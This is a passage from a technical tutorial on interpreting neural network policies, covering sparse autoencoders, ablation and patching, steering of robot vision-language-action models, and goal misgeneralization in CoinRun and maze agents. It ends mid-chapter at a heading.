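| Enemy on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | 1 |
| Low oxygen | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The next layer can recover all three, as long as only one is present at a time:

left = ReLU(h1 − h2)
right = ReLU(h2 − h1)
oxygen = 2.5 × ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

Each output is 1 in its own situation and 0 in the other two. But if enemies appear on both sides at once, the activations are (1, 1), which makes both enemy outputs 0 and the low-oxygen output 2.5. The submarine might then surface for air during an attack. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

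It also makes a unit's mean ambiguous. Here are two recordings in which at most one feature is present in each state:

| Recording | Enemy left | Enemy right | Low oxygen | Mean h1 | Mean h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of states | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3% of states | 3% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Low oxygen never occurs in recording 1 and is the most common feature in recording 2, yet the two recordings have identical means. Rank doesn't help either, because the activations of two units can't have a rank above 2. A linear probe for low oxygen would work on both recordings, since h1 + h2 is above 1 only when oxygen is low, but someone would first have to think of testing for low oxygen.

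A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition. A network with units to spare may still store its features along diagonal directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without labels. It is a separate network that a researcher trains on recorded activations after the policy has finished learning. It turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

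f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is on. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features on.

In the submarine example, the autoencoder could represent low oxygen, (0.7, 0.7), as two enemies with strengths of 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or as a single diagonal feature with a strength of 0.99. The penalty is lower for the diagonal feature, which is the correct description. The penalty is also lower for the diagonal feature when there are enemies on both sides, (1, 1), because the total strength is 1.41 rather than 2, but here that description is wrong. The autoencoder therefore confuses enemies on both sides with low oxygen, as the policy's next layer does.

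Some versions limit the number of active features directly. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes one, built for a robot policy, that has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest in each state.

### Sparse features in game and robot policies

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent learns which rule applies from whether its moves are accepted. One feature was active when the agent put circles in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. These moves succeeded about half the time, which fits a strategy of trying one rule and switching if it fails.

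To score the features for each shape and bucket, the researchers selected those that were right at least 80% of the time. Whenever the agent chose a given bucket, at least one of the features selected for that bucket was on. But when any of those features was on, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because false alarms from different features add up. The autoencoder's training loss also included a term for predicting the agent's action scores, so some of the match between features and actions came from the training itself.

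Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, they trained sparse autoencoders on these models, with four times as many features as the layer had units. They chose feature names from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the times the feature fired in new episodes.

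On OpenVLA, one of the three VLAs, many names for the autoencoder's features passed, even on a task it wasn't trained on. No names passed for single neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy. On the other two VLAs, however, some single units passed for concepts related to movement.

Single neurons can still be useful under a looser standard. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, named each neuron by the words its output weights favoured. Activating groups of "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the robot arm 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones. The researchers avoided sparse autoencoders because these need a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics, and give results that depend on the dataset.

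A common criticism is that the features found depend on the data and method. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten features as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. The rest fired only on a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low share of general features to the earlier study's averaging of all of a frame's activation vectors before training the autoencoder. In their own work, they kept the vectors separate.

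Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never fire, duplicate features, and features that change with the autoencoder's random seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a critical paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. On OpenVLA, however, two autoencoders with different seeds shared 81–83% of their named features, so these features were fairly stable.

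A sparse autoencoder may also add little when the researcher already knows what to look for. On a physical robot, linear probes found every concept on the list. In simulation, an alarm based on named features detected failures of π0.5, another of the three VLAs, about as well as one based on the full activations. A language model could also use the named features to describe what went wrong, but on OpenVLA it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

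Ahmed and colleagues then held individual features at a high value while the policy ran. On OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. On π0.5, it moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the feature for +x movement reduced the share of steps that moved in +x from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were held. The feature's name was still accurate, because it fired when the arm was about to move in +x. Directions found by supervised probes had the same reversed effect, so a probe's accuracy doesn't predict which way its direction will push the arm.

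## Changing activations to test what they do

The researchers found the reversed feature on π0.5 only by changing an activation and watching the arm. In a recording, an activation may accompany an action because it helps produce the action, or because both depend on something else in the observation. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the activation while keeping the observation the same.

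In the two-unit cart-pole policy, the unused unit h3 correlates with the action but has no effect on it. If we code a push to the right as 1 and a push to the left as −1, the correlation over the four recorded states is 0.30 for h3 and 0.82 for h1. Without h1, the agent never prefers to push right.

### Four kinds of intervention

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a recording. Patching copies activations from another run of the network. Adding a direction shifts the whole layer by a chosen vector, as in the Sokoban experiments. In the state (0.1, 0.2), where the activations are (0.3, 0) and the agent pushes right, these interventions have the following effects:

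| Intervention | New (h1, h2) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Set h1 to zero | (0, 0) | tie |
| Set h1 to its mean, 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | push right |
| Patch h2 from the state (−0.1, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.3) | tie |
| Patch both units from that state | (0, 0.3) | push left |
| Add 0.4 × (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.4) | push left |

In PyTorch, a forward hook can make these changes by returning a new output:

```python
def replace(units, value):
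    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        changed = output.clone()
        changed[:, units] = value
        return changed
    return hook

handle = policy.relu.register_forward_hook(replace(slice(0, 1), 0.0))
ablated_scores = policy(states)
handle.remove()
```

Here `slice(0, 1)` selects h1. Setting the value to 0.1 performs mean ablation, and setting it to a column of activations recorded in other states performs patching. A hook that adds a direction returns `output + direction`.

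### Activations the network never meets

Some of these activations can't occur in normal use. The two units are never on together, so (0.3, 0.3) is impossible, and a rectifier can't output −0.1. In a deeper network, the later layers weren't trained on such combinations. In the submarine example, if a researcher switches on the unit for an enemy on the left while there is an enemy on the right, the activations become (1, 1), and the next layer responds as it would to low oxygen. If the submarine then surfaced, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit controls surfacing.

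Each method has its own version of this problem:

- Zero ablation is mild for a unit that is usually off. But if a unit always outputs about 5, later layers may rely on that constant, and removing it does damage even though the unit carries no information.
- Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the mean may be a value the unit never has. The rare unit described earlier outputs either 0 or 2.0, and its mean is 0.02.
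- Patching uses real values, but they may not fit with the activations left in place. If we patch a whole layer and no connection bypasses it, the network has to output the other run's action, so the test reveals nothing about what the layer represents.
- Adding a large enough vector will disrupt almost any network. A random vector of the same length is therefore an essential control.

Mean ablation can reduce a network's accuracy more than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. As they ablated more channels, setting them to zero reduced accuracy significantly less than setting them to their means. One possible reason is that rectified units are often at zero anyway, while setting many units to their means produces a pattern of activations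 unlike that of any real image.

### Redundant units

Ablation can also miss a unit's contribution. Suppose we replace h1 with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. Setting one copy to zero halves the score for pushing right, but the agent still chooses the same action in all four states. Someone testing one unit at a time would conclude that neither copy matters, even though setting both to zero leaves the agent unable to prefer pushing right.

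Ablating groups of units helps, and so does using a more sensitive measure than the return, such as action probabilities. If the agent samples its actions, removing one copy lowers the probability of pushing right in the state (0.1, 0.2) from 57% to 54%. The return may not show such a small change, because the agent can often correct a bad push on the next step.

### Ablating control policies

Meyes and colleagues tested their damaged actors on three tasks that require different skills. In cart-pole swing-up, the agent swings a hanging pole upright and then balances it. Pendulum swing-up has no cart, and in cart-pole balancing the agent only has to keep the pole up. The actors learned with DDPG and had two hidden layers, each with ReLU units and layer normalisation.

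The team set a window of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the window along by 10 units and repeated the test. The windows covered between 5% and 90% of a layer. A 30% window in the first layer contains 120 of its 400 units and has 29 positions. The order of units in the layer is arbitrary, so a window is only a convenient group. Consecutive windows also share 110 of their 120 units, so the 29 results are far from independent.

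The effects depended on both the layer and the task:

| Task | Ablating the first layer | Ablating the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Return fell slowly and steadily as windows grew | Return fell sharply even with small windows |
| Pendulum swing-up | Return fell slowly and steadily | Windows of up to a third had little effect |
| Cart-pole balancing | Windows of up to half generally had no effect | Return fell sharply even with small windows |

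In the two swing-up tasks, some ablations raised the return above the intact agent's. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some units compete, and that removing one side helps. But with dozens of windows tested, the best result may be partly due to luck if the return varies between episodes. Repeating the best ablations on new episodes would test this.

They also calculated each unit's correlation with the actor's output over an episode. They expected ablations that left strong, distinct correlations to lower the return. In cart-pole swing-up, removing units 100–119 of the first layer fitted this expectation. Removing units 270–289 also made the agent fail, but the mean and variance of the correlations were small, so they extended the hypothesis to cover small values. In pendulum swing-up, by contrast, returns were higher when the mean and variance were both high.

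A hypothesis revised after each result needs a new experiment to test it. The recordings also came from the damaged agents' own episodes. An agent that drops the pole visits different states, which changes the correlations even for units the ablation didn't affect. The altered correlations may therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Running the intact and damaged networks on the same states would distinguish these two explanations.

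### Does each layer hold a skill?

Meyes and colleagues conclude from the table that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. The first layer mattered most in the two tasks with a swing-up, and the second in the two tasks with a cart.

This comparison is weak because each task had its own trained network, so the first layers of the balancing and swing-up agents differ by more than one missing skill. Balancing may also be easy enough that the agent doesn't need half of its first layer. With only three tasks, the two in which a layer matters will nearly always have something in common.

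One of the team's own examples suggests otherwise. A cart-pole agent with part of its first layer ablated still swung the pole up, held it upright briefly, and then dropped it. If the first layer held the swing-up skill, we would expect the swing-up to fail first. A better experiment would ablate the same units in a single cart-pole swing-up agent, either only before the pole is upright or only afterwards.

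### Two paths without a memory

The team then plotted the activations of the cart-pole swing-up agent with UMAP. The intact agent's points followed one path during the swing-up and jumped to another when the cart reached the end of the rail and reversed. During balancing, they alternated between two paths, which merged when the cart and pole were almost still and separated again when the pole began to tip. The damaged agent that dropped the pole never produced the two balancing paths. Another agent, with part of its second layer ablated, ended up spinning the pole at high speed, and its points formed a ring.

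The plots are a good way to see when a damaged agent departs from its normal behaviour. Meyes and colleagues were surprised that very similar states could produce very different activations. Their actor has no memory, so with fixed weights the same input always gives the same activations. This rules out their suggestion that the same state may evoke different activations depending on when it occurs. If the recorded activations differ, either the inputs differed or something went wrong with the recording.

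Small differences in the input are enough to explain the two paths. When the pole leans slightly right, only h1 is on in the two-unit policy, and when it leans slightly left, only h2 is on. Layer normalisation can make this difference much larger. The pre-activations, a + v and −(a + v), have a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the size of a + v. Normalising them and applying the rectifier therefore gives (1, 0) for any lean to the right and (0, 1) for any lean to the left, however small. (Real implementations add a tiny constant, which matters only when a + v is very close to zero.) The team links the two paths to the two directions of cart movement.

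A simple check is to save the exact inputs from the balancing phase, shuffle them, and run them through the actor again. Each input should produce the same activations as before.

### Do selective units matter more?

It's tempting to explain a policy through the units that respond to only one thing. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units are especially important in image classifiers. They scored each unit's selectivity as

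selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean for all other classes. The score is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if its mean is the same for every class. For a policy, we could use actions in place of classes. Then h1 scores 1, but so would an unused copy of h1 with outgoing weights of zero.

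The researchers ablated units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by the increase in the classifier's loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with importance. In a CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others.

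Morcos and colleagues also ablated units cumulatively. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images were also more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Dropout made networks robust to ablation only up to about the share of units it had removed during training. They point out that a network could reach this level of robustness by storing just enough copies of the same information.

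Such copies also weaken the single-unit result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading, and that a later study that ablated units cumulatively suggested selectivity was beneficial. It also cites work on another kind of selectivity, for edge orientation, in which ablating the most selective units did more damage.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. The networks didn't need selectivity, and learning it sometimes impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the early epochs of training, which an ablation at the end of training would miss.

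These experiments show that a unit being easy to describe is poor evidence that the network depends on it. They all used image classifiers, so they don't establish how selective units behave in policies.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Experiments on CoinRun, a game whose levels are randomly generated by a program, combined readable features with a causal test. The agent has to avoid buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava on its way to a coin. It saw one 64 by 64 image at a time, with its speed painted in the corner, and trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network had five convolutional layers, and the agent failed about one level in 200.

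The researchers first used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. Let F be the value estimate as a function of one hidden layer's activations A. The attribution of activation i is

Aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂Aᵢ at αA) dα

A program calculates the attribution of activation i by scaling the whole layer from zero to its recorded values, averaging the value estimate's sensitivity to activation i along the way, and multiplying that average by the activation's recorded value. The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0). If F is linear, each attribution is the activation times its weight.

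The researchers then grouped the channels of the third convolutional layer by their attributions. Some groups responded to recognisable objects, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it.

To test these labels, they edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored one group's direction, v. For each vector of channel activations h, this has the same effect as replacing it with

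h − v(v·h)/‖v‖²

before the next layer. Because each direction consisted mostly of one channel, the edit was close to a zero ablation of that channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted what caused the failures:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
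| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits mostly caused the failures expected from their labels. This result is much stronger evidence for the labels than the attributions alone, since an edit that only disrupted the network in general would have caused failures of every kind. Some right-moving enemies also became dangerous, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

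But the edited agent could still partly detect buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of doing so. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did when they were visible. Repeating the edit could remove only about half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws before its other skills suffered.

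The team also found that agents trained on more varied levels had more readable features. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged whether eight features of each agent were interpretable. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
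| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Their explanation is that an agent trained on a few levels can memorise them, while one trained on many has to recognise objects. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how long each level took.

The judgements were subjective, however. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

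### Redirecting a maze policy

Editing a feature can also change where an agent goes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training, and when it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner instead.

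About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers looked at the grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's position. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

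A broader comparison gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching changed the action probabilities as follows:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese channels, as expected. But over two-thirds of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. The average may also hide large changes at a few important squares.

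Next, the researchers changed just one of 32,768 activations, setting it to 5.5 in one channel at the grid position matching a chosen part of the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. However, the researchers had tuned the value by hand and couldn't send the agent everywhere. Places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

To measure how well these changes controlled the agent, the researchers removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At these probabilities per step, the agent would follow a 10-step path without error 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either change, so the network must have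 other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent when added but did not repel it when subtracted. Adding and subtracting the same vector may therefore not have opposite effects.

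Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. It also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The researchers describe the channels as representing a goal. The results also fit a simpler description: the channels pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, and later layers determine whether the agent goes there.

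### Steering robot arms

Steering a robot policy means changing its activations while it runs so that the robot moves differently. In simulation, Häon and colleagues' "fast" neurons moved an arm further than their "slow" ones. They also tried steering π0-FAST, another VLA, on a physical arm by fixing six chosen neurons at a value of 10. They compared this with using random neurons, adding a word to the instruction, and changing nothing.

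Steering the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower than in any other condition, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy's normal movements were already high and fast. Steering random neurons also had little effect, and adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, while the researchers calculated what the steered policy would have done at each step. The test therefore shows that steering changed the predicted actions, but not that it made the robot complete its task more slowly.

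They measured how the arm moved, not how often it succeeded. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured both for OpenVLA, on four sets of simulated manipulation tasks. They tried to raise either the arm's height or its speed by fixing neurons at a constant value. They also tested two controllers that adjusted the value at each step. One used a standard feedback formula based on the gap between the actual and desired height or speed, and the other was a small policy trained with reinforcement learning. The table averages their results over the four sets:

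| Steering | Success, height test | Mean height | Success, speed test | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| Feedback formula | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Strong fixed steering ruined the policy. In one task, the arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was meant to go into. The controllers avoided this damage, but on average they hardly changed the arm's height or speed. Babu and colleagues argue that these averages are poor measures because the arm has to stay low or still while grasping. They prefer to measure how far the arm's height or speed exceeds a threshold, but this also changed little under the learned controller. That controller's success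 rate may be higher because it was trained with a reward for completing the task.

The results were better on a separate set of pick-and-place tasks, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success rose from 40% to 48.9%. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. A steering experiment should therefore report both the intended change and the success rate.

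### Replaying one task during another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) patched activations throughout whole episodes. They recorded a VLA's activations during one task, then copied them step by step into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, the actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the new one 99.6% of the time, and success at the new task fell to 2.6%. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

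This result is less informative than it sounds because of where Grant and colleagues patched. π0.5 generates its movements with a separate 18-layer network, the action expert. They overwrote the action expert's last two layers at every position that holds an action. This is close to patching both units of the two-unit policy, because it leaves the current camera image little opportunity to affect the output. The arm would probably repeat the old movements whatever the activations represented.

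They repeated the experiment on a physical arm. The patched arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random vectors of the same size, it switched in only one of 48 trials, so the effect wasn't just disruption. When they moved the object 10–15 cm, the patched arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. Without patching, the arm went to the new position, so the intact policy was using what the camera showed, at least for shifts of this size.

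The replay was also less complete in other models. By the same measure, the recorded task prevailed 52.1% of the time in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5. When the researchers compared the arm's velocity instead of the model's actions, the figure for GR00T was only 6.7%.

Ablating single features found by sparse autoencoders had no effect in 28–92% of combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, though ablating a feature that plays no part in a task would also have no effect.

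A more selective intervention gave clearer evidence about goals. The researchers removed the instruction and edited only the activations at the instruction's positions in the part of the model that processes images and language. In four of the five VLAs, this restored the model's choice of task, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The rest of the network still had to use the current scene to turn the goal into movements.

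## Same statistics, different policies

A layer's statistics don't determine what its policy does. We can prove this with the two-unit cart-pole policy, which is small enough that we can change its weights and work out every action by hand. We need experiments to find out how much this matters in trained networks.

### One policy with many statistics

Suppose we multiply h1's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100. In the state (0.1, 0.2), h1 now outputs 30 instead of 0.3, but the score for pushing right is still 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. The agent acts as before in every state. On the four recorded states, the statistics are:

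| | h1 before | h1 after | h2 before | h2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dormancy score | 1 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Share of zeros | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At the thresholds of 0.025 and 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used for resets, h2 is now dormant, although it produces every left push. Their reset method would set its outgoing weight to zero, and the agent would then never prefer to push left until further training corrected this. They acknowledge that units with low activations could in theory affect what the network computes but expect them to matter less than active ones, whereas in this example h2 matters exactly as much as h1.

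The same trick works for any ReLU unit and any positive number c, because

ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z)

If z is positive, both sides equal cz, and otherwise both are zero. Now take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u, and replace these with cw, cb and u/c. For an input x, the unit's contribution to the next layer is

(u/c) ReLU(cw·x + cb) = (u/c) c ReLU(w·x + b) = u ReLU(w·x + b)

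The next layer receives the same numbers as before for every input, so the policy is unchanged. Each unit can have its own factor c. If C is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the activation matrix changes from H to HC.

Any unit that fires at least once in the recording can therefore have any positive mean. If none of a layer's D units are dead, we can produce any set of positive dormancy scores that sums to D without changing any action. Variances, effective rank, PCA plots and CKA also depend on C. Firing frequencies, dead units and on/off patterns stay the same because C doesn't change which activations are zero. The strict rank also stays the same.

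The rule also holds for leaky ReLU. It fails for tanh, because tanh(100z) isn't 100 tanh(z), though we can still flip the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its weights. Layer normalisation before a rectifier usually still allows the rescaling, because most versions multiply each normalised value by a learned gain and add a learned offset, and we can multiply the gain and offset by c instead of the incoming weights.

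### Four policies with the same activations

Now restore the original weights. Swapping the two output weights leaves every activation the same but reverses every action, and other output weights give two more policies:

| Score for right | Score for left | Action if a + v > 0 | Action if a + v < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | h2 | push right | push left |
| h2 | h1 | push left | push right |
| h1 + h2 | 0 | push right | push right |
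| 0 | h1 + h2 | push left | push left |

On a shared set of states, all four policies have the same means, ranks and dormancy scores, and a probe for a + v would do equally well on each. The original and reversed policies also have the same output-layer averages. Both have a mean of 0.1 for each action score and push right in half of the recorded states. Pairing activations with actions distinguishes these two policies, because h1's correlation with pushing right is 0.82 in the original and −0.82 in the reversed one.

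In their own rollouts, the policies would also visit different states. The reversed policy drives the cart away from under the pole, so a + v grows and the mean activations grow with it. But anyone watching the pole fall would already know something was wrong.

Parts of a trained agent can also use the same layer differently. In the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and the critic shared a convolutional network but treated the end wall differently. The shared layers' statistics can't show this difference because they are the same for both.

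### Agreement on every recorded state

Suppose that a recording contains only the states (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2), where the velocity is always twice the angle. Another policy ignores the velocity:

h1 = ReLU(3a)
h2 = ReLU(−3a)

In both states, the angle-only policy has the same activations as the original and takes the same action. The two policies differ at (0.1, −0.2), where the pole leans right but is already swinging back. The original computes a + v = −0.1 and pushes left, while the angle-only policy pushes right. Barez and colleagues warned that matching outputs can hide different computations, and in the first two states the hidden activations match too.

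Policies can also differ because of a unit that is dead in the recording. If we add h4 = ReLU(a + v − 1) to the original policy and connect it to the score for pushing left with a weight of 10, the new unit outputs zero in all four recorded states, so removing it would seem harmless. But it makes the agent push left when it should push right once a + v exceeds about 1.11.

### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so the two were correlated, as angle and velocity were in the two-state recording. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agents mostly ignored it.

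Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. On 50,000 new levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random between running right, jumping right, and moving down and right. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

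Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Their agents ran into the coin somewhat more often than this, so the coin may still have had a weak influence.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Maze agents needed more variety in training. Those trained to find cheese near the top-right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

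Agents can also confuse two visual features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which suggests that it had learned colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, found that agents' choices between the gem and the red line were clearly correlated with their choices between a green line and a red line. An apparent preference for shape may therefore come from the colour channel an agent uses to detect its goal, since yellow appears in both the red and green channels. The study suggests that the channel used can vary with the random seed, so agents trained the same way could end up with different goals.

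### Recordings that could have revealed the difference

Recordings from the CoinRun training levels could not have shown what the agents were pursuing. Whenever an agent approached the coin, it also approached the wall, so a probe for "coin nearby" could succeed by detecting the wall. Even a probe that did detect the coin wouldn't show that the agent would go to the coin if it were placed elsewhere. The coin features from the buzzsaw experiments have the same limitation, because the game's default levels also have the coin at the right-hand end.

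Pairs of images that differ only in the coin would have been more useful. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images with and without a coin, from different stages of a level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The same comparison would work on a hidden layer. If the activations are identical with and without the coin, and no connection bypasses the layer, nothing after the layer can respond to the coin. If they differ, the layer contains some information about the coin, and the next step is to patch in the activations from the image without the coin and see whether the action probabilities change.

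Mini and colleagues could identify channels that track the cheese only because they moved the cheese. In the training mazes, a channel that marks the cheese and one that marks the top-right corner would look alike. A label such as "wants the corner" would also have been too simple, since their agent went to the corner only some of the time.

An agent that ignores the moved coin might be trying to reach the wall or simply to go right, and only the test with the passable wall distinguished these explanations. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the value estimate gave weaker evidence. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared more important to the critic.

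Armstrong and colleagues also used new states to correct the problem. Their algorithm compared the training images with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The training levels alone couldn't have distinguished the two. A person chose the coin reward, and further training raised the success rate to 71.70%.

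### Testing the methods on a known system

Researchers can check an analysis by applying it to a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording did this with methods from neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari console while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and remove any of them.

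| Analysis | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games and 385 stopped only some | No transistor is specialised for a game, and each helps with simple functions such as addition |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors showed a strong relationship | The five examples they display have no direct role in setting the brightness |
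| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components tracked the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

These methods resemble the analyses in earlier sections: ablating units, correlating them with a property of the screen, and finding the main directions of a layer. They revealed real structure, but not the organisation engineers use to explain the chip. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this.

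The chip is only loosely comparable to a policy network. It reads each game's instructions from memory, so much of what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall isn't in its transistors, whereas a policy network stores what it has learned in its weights. The researchers also recorded only the start-up of each game, and they say that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Their results are therefore a reason to test an analysis on policies with known solutions, but not evidence that it will fail on trained policies.

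### Equal use, unequal variance

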